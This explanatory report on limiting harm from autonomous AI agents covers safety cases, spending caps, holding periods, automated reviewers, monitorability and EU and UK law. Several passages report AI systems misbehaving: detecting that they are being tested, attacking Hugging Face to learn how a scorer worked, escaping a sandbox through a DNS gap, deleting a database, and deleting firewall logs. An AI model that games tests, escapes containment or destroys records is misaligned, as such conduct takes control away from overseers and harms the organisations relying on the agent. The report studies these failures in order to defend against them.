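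A model may also behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because ordinary software in them recognised the test conditions. A language model could pick up similar clues, such as invented customers or unrealistic order numbers. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, as they would all contain the same clues. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while being tested, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The shop could run the agent on copies of real requests without letting its actions take effect, and later compare error rates in testing and live use. A gap would be a warning, although ordinary changes in customers' requests could also cause one. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend.

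### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby use the broader term "assurance case", which also covers properties such as security. The argument breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one.

For the shop, the main claim might be that mistaken refunds will cost no more than $2,000 a month and that no customer will lose money permanently. One supporting claim is that no refund exceeds the original payment. The evidence is a few lines of code in the payment system, which engineers have read and tested, so this claim does not depend on the agent behaving well. Another is that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1 percent of valid returns. To support that, the shop needs several hundred marked cases and continued sampling. A third is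 that refused customers can reach a clerk with the authority to overturn the decision.

This structure lets the shop make a stronger claim than it could by testing the agent alone. Suppose 300 clean trials show that the agent attempts an excessive refund less than 1 percent of the time, and 30,000 clean trials show that the payment program lets through fewer than one such attempt in 10,000. If the two fail independently, fewer than about one request in a million leads to an excessive refund. Testing that claim directly would take three million trials, but a computer can quickly run and mark 30,000 trials of a simple program.

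Bloomfield and Rushby favour arguments of this kind, which place as little trust as possible in the AI and more in simpler systems that check it. They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, which relies on training, testing and safeguards inside the AI itself. They complain that its supporters often fail to assess potential harms realistically, but they do not reject it altogether. A simple program can check the amount of a refund but not whether a photograph shows a damaged bottle, so some checks have to use AI too.

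The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the agent and the payment program fail independently. If both read the same corrupted order record, they will fail together, and the one-in-a-million figure will be far too low. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves stress that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that each work as specified.

Critics of safety cases also make the broader complaint that the people who write them usually want the system approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could cause harm. One earlier example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review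 found in 2009 that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

Supporters can reply that a written argument, unlike a test score, at least gives outsiders something specific to challenge. How much this helps depends on how well those outsiders can assess the argument. The UK operating model would require independent assurance and an external audit at R4. But *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University, describes standards and accreditation for AI auditors as still evolving, and assurance for systems based on language models as at an early stage. Even without an agreed standard, an auditor can ask the shop which results would make it withdraw the agent, and whether anyone is looking for those results.

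## What can limit harm when nobody approves each action?

When nobody approves each action, an organisation can still restrict what an agent can do, delay its actions, send selected ones to a person, and keep the means to trace and stop its work. These measures limit the harm from mistakes, including those too rare to appear in the tests that estimate how often an agent goes wrong.

The online shop's refund agent can show what each measure adds. Assume that it pays from an account holding $600,000. On a normal day it makes 200 refunds averaging $54, or $10,800 in total, but the payment system would accept ten refunds a minute. The shop sets four limits:

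- The payment system refuses any refund above $500.
- It stops paying once the day's refunds reach $20,000.
- Money leaves the account 24 hours after the agent requests the refund.
- A person must approve any refund above $200.

In the worst case, a fault makes the agent pay out as much as it can from midnight at the start of Saturday, and nobody notices until noon on Monday.

### Limits outside the model

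The shop could write "never refund more than $500" in the agent's instructions, but a model does not always follow instructions. A few lines of code in the payment system would block a larger refund every time. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) extends this idea to whole applications. Developers specify a "behavioral envelope" of what the agents may do, and separate software enforces it whenever an agent uses a tool, reads data or contacts another agent. The application's safety then does not depend on the agents following instructions. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of the main mechanisms, but it gives little idea of how much harm those mechanisms would prevent in a live service.

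With no limits, a single payment could empty the shop's account. A $500 limit on each refund prevents this, and it also blocks a $54.04 refund that a misplaced decimal point has turned into $5,404. But 1,200 refunds of $500 could still empty the account in two hours. A daily limit of $20,000 keeps the shop's loss over the three days to at most $60,000. The daily limit has to cover all the shop's agents together, or ten agents could lose ten times as much.

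Limits on totals matter more as agents work for longer. OpenAI points out that many controls either block a single action or ask the user to approve it, which is not enough to track how a task is developing over hours, days or weeks. A daily limit on total refunds is crude, but it limits harm even when each refund looks acceptable by itself.

Narrow permissions stop an agent from doing things outside its job. The refund agent's credential should let it read orders and request refunds, but not raise its own limits, add a bank account or delete records. A credential this narrow would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. But the refund agent can still misuse the access it needs, for example by refunding the wrong customer.

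Ordinary code can also enforce rules that must always hold, such as refunding only the original card, and never more than the customer paid. A prompt injection then cannot send money to a stranger, although a dishonest customer might still use one to get a refund on goods they keep. These rules rely on accurate order records, so the worst case here assumes that the records are corrupted and the rules fail.

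An isolated environment, or sandbox, cuts an agent off from networks and files outside it. It works better for a coding agent, which can then break things without affecting customers, than for a refund agent, which needs access to the payment system. An agent can still do damage inside the sandbox, and it can also escape. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up, so a sandbox that contained one model may not contain its replacement. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI research model escaped through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

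### Delays and backups

The holding period gives staff time to cancel a refund. By noon on Monday, the $40,000 that the agent requested on Saturday and Sunday could have left the account, but staff could still cancel Monday's $20,000. If they had checked the refunds before midnight on Saturday, they would have lost nothing. If nobody checks the pending refunds, a holding period only postpones the loss. Without the limit on the daily total, the holding period would not have saved any money, because the agent could have requested the whole $600,000 on Saturday.

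Delays work for payments and deletions, which can usually wait. They are less useful for a chatbot, whose users want an answer immediately. They also can't help once an email containing a customer's data has reached the wrong person.

Making actions reversible avoids the wait. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, can edit files inside a project without review, because version control (software that records every change) lets the developer inspect the edits and restore the old text. Backups do the same for data, but only up to the last copy, so a shop that backs up its orders every night could lose a day's worth. The copies also have to be somewhere the agent cannot delete them, and staff need to practise restoring them.

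### Sending selected actions to a person

If ten refunds a day exceed $200 and each takes two minutes to review, the approval rule takes up 20 minutes of staff time a day. The rule prevents large individual mistakes but does little to stop a repeated fault, since 100 refunds of $200 would reach the limit on the daily total without anyone's approval. The table shows the effect of removing each limit in turn, assuming that the reviewer refuses every wrong refund.

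| Limits in force | Largest single wrong refund | Largest loss by noon on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| All four | $200 | $40,000 |
| All except the $500 limit | $200 | $40,000 |
| All except the daily total | $200 | $600,000 |
| All except the holding period | $200 | $60,000 |
| All except human approval | $500 | $40,000 |

If the reviewer approves everything by reflex, the $500 limit reduces the largest single wrong refund from $20,000 to $500. The table shows no benefit from the limit only because its figures are based on a perfect reviewer.

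### How an automated reviewer works

Listing every dangerous command that a coding agent might produce is much harder than writing a dollar threshold, so some developers use a model to decide which actions to stop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such automated reviewer in detail.

Fixed rules apply first and let the agent read files and edit the project without review. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the reviewer, a Claude model. Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages. This stops the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the reviewer. But the reviewer lacks context as a result. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether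 the agent looked up that name or made it up.

The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. It has more than twenty default rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using untrusted code or credentials, and bypassing the review of shared systems. It must also judge whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise deleting the copies that colleagues share.

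When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands the decision to a person. If the agent has no way to ask a person, the software ends the process.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
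|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

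With a 17 percent miss rate, an agent that tried three versions of a dangerous action would have a 43 percent chance of getting at least one past the reviewer (1 − 0.83³), if the reviewer judged each attempt independently. The real chance is probably lower, since the reviewer is likely to treat similar attempts alike. False alarms can also trigger the handover. At a rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would get 20 of them in about 5,000 harmless actions.

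The automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's later experiment. Anthropic still calls the reviewer "arguably a regression" for anyone who does check every action carefully.

### When the reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses

A reviewer's test score can overstate how much protection the reviewer adds. An agent usually does not attempt actions it recognises as harmful, so most of the harmful actions that reach the reviewer are ones the agent failed to recognise. If both use the same model, the reviewer is likely to miss many of them too.

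Suppose a test presents a reviewer model with 1,000 harmful actions. In 900 of them the harm is obvious, and the model detects it 98 percent of the time. The other 100 look legitimate, and the model detects the harm only 20 percent of the time. It would block 882 of the obvious actions and 20 of the deceptive ones, for an overall score of about 90 percent.

In real use, an agent built on the same model would attempt only 18 of the obvious actions and 80 of the deceptive ones. The reviewer would block nearly all of the 18 but only 16 of the 80, so 64 of the 98 attempts would get through. A reviewer with the same 90 percent score but unrelated weaknesses would let through about ten of the 98.

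Anthropic's results fit this pattern. Its reviewer missed 17 percent of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted but only 5.7 percent of the invented ones. However, the invented cases were all data theft and the real ones were not, so the gap may have another cause.

Using another supplier's model as the reviewer may help, but models from different suppliers can fail on the same cases, as they did in the money-laundering test. A fixed rule doesn't share a model's weaknesses. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes companies that combine fixed rules with an automated reviewer. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous commands outright and leave the rest to the reviewer. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a company that serves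 small businesses, still checks every action by hand when working on live systems. The article is marketing for Anthropic's product, so it is better evidence of how firms set up their controls than of how well the controls work.

### Are agents becoming harder to monitor?

Automated reviewers also depend on how much an agent's behaviour reveals. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that tests leading models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the newest ones, some faster than AISI expected.

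Overseers may lose one source of evidence, the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

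AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, found in May 2026 that existing monitoring methods largely work well on current systems but rest on foundations that are likely to erode. The experts disagreed about whether watching what agents do and blocking or undoing suspicious actions will be enough. Anthropic's reviewer takes this approach, so a less informative chain of thought would not directly weaken it. But it cannot catch an agent whose plan is visible only in its reasoning and whose individual actions all look harmless.

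The shop's cap on the daily total would limit the loss to the same amount whether the agent had made an honest mistake or was hiding its plan, because the cap does not depend on monitoring the agent's reasoning.

### Logs and stop controls

Logs help staff notice a fault sooner and find the customers it affected, though they do not prevent a wrong refund. The consultancy Scott Logic advises recording which agent acted, which version of the model it used, whether it was acting for a person, and what authority it had. The agent must not be able to alter these records. The patching agent in the six agencies' guidance had that ability and deleted the firewall logs.

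Logs are more useful when software monitors them. The refund agent normally makes about eight refunds an hour, so the shop could pause it automatically if it reached 30 in an hour. At worst, the agent would request 30 refunds totaling $6,000 in three minutes, and all of that money would still be in the holding period. But an agent that made five wrong refunds a day would never trigger the pause.

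A stop control lets people intervene when automatic rules miss a fault. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, presented in November 2026, that connects every job in the company's research systems in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation. It halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and if Control Room goes down, output stops. Stopping is the safer choice for research, but a hospital or a security team might be worse off if its agents stopped whenever the control system had a fault.

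In 35 seconds, the refund agent can make five or six more refunds, worth at most $1,200. The PocketOS deletion took just over a quarter of that time. A job with 1,200 agents, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, can do almost 12 hours of combined agent work in 35 seconds. Halting a model's output does not recall commands it has already sent, and a program the agent has started elsewhere may keep running.

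The decision to stop can take much longer than the stop itself. The agent in the September escape kept running for two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), and TechSpot reports that the kill switch failed. In that time, the refund agent could make 1,500 refunds of $200, worth $300,000. The $20,000 daily total would block further refunds after ten minutes for the rest of the day, even if nobody touched the stop control.

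Control Room covers OpenAI's own research, so a shop that rents a model needs its own way to cut off an agent. Cancelling the agent's credential in the payment system would be a good choice, because it blocks the agent's access to that system even if the agent keeps running.

### What the limits cost

The holding period makes every honest customer wait an extra day. The shop could exempt refunds of up to $50, capping them at a total of $2,000 a day within the overall daily limit of $20,000. At least 40 customers a day could then get their money immediately, and the most the shop could lose by noon on Monday would rise only from $40,000 to $42,000.

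Limits also stop legitimate work. If refunds tripled after Christmas to $32,400 a day, a daily limit of $20,000 would hold up $12,400, or about 230 customers' refunds. Staff could handle those cases, but at two minutes each they would need nearly eight hours a day. A shop that knows its busy season can raise the limit for a few weeks and accept a larger possible loss.

It is harder to measure how much legitimate work an automated reviewer stops. Vorwerck reports that roughly 10 percent of sessions at Gusto since mid-May had included a blocked action, which the article treats as a sign that the reviewer was useful. But if the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, about 10 percent of sessions with 26 actions would include a block even if no agent tried anything dangerous. Gusto would have to check whether the blocks were justified. The benefit to users is clearer, since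 Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Scott Logic warns that overly strict controls can remove the value of using AI. They can also make staff less careful. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, wrote their broad approval rules for convenience. Sandboxes can also tempt people to take shortcuts, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. At the shop, an engineer in a hurry might give the agent an administrator's credential, and managers would then wrongly believe that its access was still limited.

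The shop can require a second person to approve any change in the agent's permissions. It can also loosen limits that achieve little. If staff have approved every refund above $200 for months, and a careful check of those refunds finds no mistakes, the shop could raise the threshold to $300. The largest mistaken refund that could go out unreviewed would rise by $100, but the most the shop could lose by noon on Monday would still be $40,000.

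## What does the law require, and who answers for a failure?

The online shop chose its own limits on refunds, and AI law would have required few of them. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI systems from December 2027, mainly those that affect access to things like jobs, credit and public benefits. Most customer-service, coding and security agents fall outside those rules. When any of these systems does harm, the organisation that used it is usually held responsible first, but it is much less settled who else shares the responsibility.

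### Which systems need oversight

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or if its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III. Annex III (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers eight areas, and the uses it lists include recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, dispatching ambulances, and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

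The grant model that decided borderline applications by chance would be high-risk if the grant counted as an essential benefit. The refund agent would not be, because nothing on the list covers refunds. The credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, components used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. The oversight rules therefore do not normally cover an agent that isolates servers during an attack, even if a mistake could shut down a service that thousands of people use.

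Some of the exclusions matter more than they seem to. The European Commission gives the example of a system that only suggests which official should assess an application for benefits. The choice of official can decide the case, as the asylum decisions in Miami showed, even though the system itself does not evaluate anyone.

Many agents have no single use, which makes them hard to classify under a list of intended uses. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's existing definitions cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on them as preliminary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses draft guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if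 other materials suggested such uses were feasible.

An agent that is not high-risk still has to comply with other rules. Since August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have applied to agents that deal with the public. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers also have duties under data protection and cybersecurity law.

### What Article 14 and Article 26 require

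Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to assess applications for small loans, and a clerk confirms each refusal. Credit scoring is on the list, so the agent is high-risk. Article 14 puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who do this must be able to:

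- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The law requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that shows an applicant's payslips beside the agent's reading of them. It can also specify one for the bank to carry out, such as a second check on a sample of refusals.

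Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. There, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exemptions for policing, migration and border control.

The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to believe the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend it and tell the provider and the regulator. It must also tell applicants that it uses AI in decisions about them.

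Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles, which they read as requiring providers to specify oversight measures but not requiring deployers to implement them. The text gives some support for a stricter reading. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and leaves them free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's measures, which implies that deployers must implement those measures in some way.

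Article 27 also requires public bodies and lenders, among others, to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before they use it, and to describe how they have arranged human oversight. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for this assessment.

### The postponed timetable

As of December 2026, none of these duties on high-risk systems applies. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that governments adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

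The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. These standards translate the Act's general requirements into detailed ones, and a company that follows them can presume it complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

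Even complete standards may leave a lot open. Gardhouse and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe how to measure accuracy without setting a minimum level, whereas the draft British operating model does set minimums.

The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models already apply. Uuk says the Commission has used them to question OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

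### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Until December 2027, a loan applicant who wants a person to review a refusal must rely mainly on data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

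Much then depends on the word "solely" in Article 22. Under the EU guidelines, a refusal still counts as solely automated if a clerk merely rubber-stamps it. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A supplier therefore can't always avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to its customer.

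This law may change too. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) sets out the position on simplifying data protection rules that governments agreed on 21 October. They still have to negotiate the changes with the European Parliament.

Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replaced it on 5 February 2026, turning a general ban with exceptions into permission with safeguards. Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that the stricter restriction now covers only significant decisions that use special category data, such as health or ethnicity. For an ordinary loan, the bank can let the agent refuse applicants by itself if the bank informs them, lets them respond and contest the decision, and gives them access to a person.

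The British rules apply to automated decisions, which Leiu's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines as those with no "meaningful human involvement". Later regulations may specify what "meaningful" means, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. Until they do, a bank has some incentive to add a clerk who does very little and argue that the safeguards no longer apply.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to prepare for human oversight before the first application arrives, while the GDPR lets an applicant ask for human intervention after a refusal. Neither law sets a minimum for how many of the system's errors a human reviewer should catch.

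### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an AI agent's tools, data and freedom to act before they deploy it, and to divide responsibility clearly among their staff and suppliers. It also advises them to test and monitor the agent, and to give users enough information and training to use it responsibly. It recommends that people approve actions at chosen checkpoints, such as before an irreversible step, and that the organisation keep checking whether that approval still works.

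Singapore's framework is based on what an agent can do, whereas Annex III classifies systems by their purpose. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had access to a command that could destroy a company's records, so Singapore's advice would have applied to it. Article 14 would not have applied, because the agent had no high-risk purpose. But Singapore's advice is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule unless another law covers its conduct.

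### Do these duties ask too much of people?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Green argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to recognize an algorithm's errors and often override its correct outputs. He argued that the policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, even though that official corrects very little.

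Later evidence supports the claim about ability, at least for repetitive approvals, since testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The claim about false reassurance is harder to test, because we would need to know which systems a government would have rejected if nobody had promised a human check.

Gardhouse and colleagues extend the criticism to agents, which can act faster than people can follow and may work with other agents. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody has anticipated those events. Restoring an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. Suppliers also need to know a lot about the model inside their product to explain its failures to a deployer, but Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act does not make model developers disclose enough. Oversight also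 costs money and reduces the independence that makes agents worth buying.

These objections apply most strongly when a person watches a fast agent and hopes to intervene in time. But Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. If a supplier finds that people can't oversee its loan agent, it has a reason to change the agent, perhaps by holding each refusal for a day, as the shop did with refunds. If no change is enough, the agent does not meet the requirement. This could make some products unlawful or unprofitable for high-risk uses, which may be justified where a mistake can deprive someone of their income.

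Oversight can also apply to the design of a system, the decision to deploy it and the organisation that runs it. Green proposes a similar remedy, in which agencies would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the system. In the bank's case, someone would have to test whether clerks catch planted errors before the bank could rely on the clerks.

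Developers of the most powerful models already have duties of this kind. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code is voluntary, and Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta.

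Moving oversight up to the organisation has drawbacks. Even if a board accepts a 1 percent error rate, the applicants affected by those errors still need a way to challenge decisions. Organisations can also approve their own paperwork too easily. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, and the Act gives citizens no right to sue under it, so much of its enforcement depends on regulators. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff across six units in late 2025, and only some of those units enforce the Act.

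McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the human overseer needs a real job, and that oversight should cost a little at first and save much more later. The loan clerk, for example, might investigate 20 disputed refusals a day and report recurring problems, instead of confirming 400.

### Who answers for one bad loan refusal?

Suppose a customer in Britain applies to the bank for £8,000 to buy a car. The agent mistakes three months' income for a full year's and recommends refusal, and the clerk confirms it after 40 seconds. The customer borrows the money elsewhere at 24 percent a year instead of 9 percent and pays about £2,140 more over three years of monthly payments.

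The customer would complain first to the bank, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) suggests the bank could not blame the agent. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket, but a page on the same website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

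The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The airline case also concerned false information, while the bank's customer received a wrong decision. A bank is generally free to refuse a loan, so the customer would have to show that it broke a duty, for example by using inaccurate data or treating the customer unfairly. Still, the airline case shows that an organisation gains little by describing its software as a separate party.

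Variation could make other disputes harder. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whether a trader had taken advantage of a mistake when its program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. A program has no knowledge, so the court looked at what the programmer had known. That made sense because the program was deterministic and did only what the programmer had set it to do. The same approach could be harder to apply to the loan agent, because nobody who built it knew what it would do with this customer's payslips.

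If the bank bought the AI agent, it may be able to recover money from the supplier, depending on the contract. It is less clear whether the supplier also answers to the public. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, over alleged discrimination by its screening tools. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley argue that Workday was legally an agent of the employers that used its tools, meaning that it acted on their behalf. In May 2025 the judge allowed older applicants to bring age discrimination claims together. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated.

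In March 2026 another federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped for customers through their Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed to this but Amazon had not, and the judge treated the access as Perplexity's own. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The dispute was about access to a website, not a harmful decision, so the ruling is little help to the bank's customer.

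Under the AI Act, the bank could take on the supplier's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an organisation becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A bank that turned a general office agent into a loan assessor would therefore have duties under Article 14 as well as Article 26. But a company that made only the income-checking tool the agent uses might fall outside the Act's main categories. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it.

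The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against model developers, but only for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers harm must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people have a right to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component, such as the model inside an agent, can also be liable.

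The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help the customer with the loan, even if they lived in Ireland. If an agent that controlled a home's heating let the pipes freeze and burst, the owner could claim. PocketOS could not have claimed for its lost data, because only individuals can claim and the data was for business use.

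It is unclear whether an AI product that makes an error in one run out of 1,000 is legally defective. A developer might argue that the product is safe because the other 999 runs go well. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the EU's Court of Justice held that if devices in a series have a potential defect, a court may treat them all as defective without proof that a particular one is faulty. A claimant could argue by analogy that a known failure rate makes an AI product defective. But patients depend on pacemakers to stay alive, so courts may accept a higher failure rate in less critical products.

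The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it has, and can presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by later updates under their control, which matters for a model that changes every few months.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires financial firms to record what each senior manager is responsible for. If a firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can take action against the manager responsible, but only by showing that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

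In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. Managers who buy AI could be penalised for the same failing, since most financial firms rely on suppliers' assurances about the systems they buy.

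The move from recommending to acting, which the Mills Review described in July 2026, affects what counts as a reasonable step. A manager whose agent only makes recommendations might point to trained clerks who decide each case, but if the agent acts by itself, the manager would need other evidence, such as test results, spending limits, monitoring and a working stop control. The regime does not make a manager liable for every wrong refusal, and one misread payslip would probably not lead to action. A manager who knew the agent often misread irregular incomes and left it running would be in a much weaker position.

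### The moral crumple zone

The clerk is the easiest person to blame, because the log shows their name beside the refusal. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the system's design had contributed to them.

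In 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona with a bicycle. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. American accident investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and that its software had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

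The case also shows the limits of Elish's idea. Vasquez had a clear duty to watch the road and could have braked. An operator with little control can still misuse it. The bank's clerk might have seen the mistake by opening the payslips, which takes a few seconds. Whether it is fair to blame the clerk depends on whether the bank's targets left time to open them and whether the clerk could overrule the agent without penalty.

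Oversight laws could leave more staff taking the blame for failures they had little control over, if organisations comply merely by attaching a person's name to each decision. Article 26 offers some protection, because it makes the bank responsible for ensuring that the clerk has the necessary competence, authority and support. If the bank failed to do so, the clerk's approval would be evidence against the bank.

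### What evidence would assign responsibility fairly?

To assign responsibility for the refusal, an investigator needs to know what each party controlled and what it knew at the time. The table gives examples of evidence that would point to each party.

| Party | Evidence of its responsibility |
|---|---|
| Model developer | The model often misreads income dates, and the developer knew but gave no warning |
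| Supplier | Its software passed only the first page of each payslip to the model |
| Bank | It skipped a check that the supplier recommended, or set a target of 60 reviews an hour |
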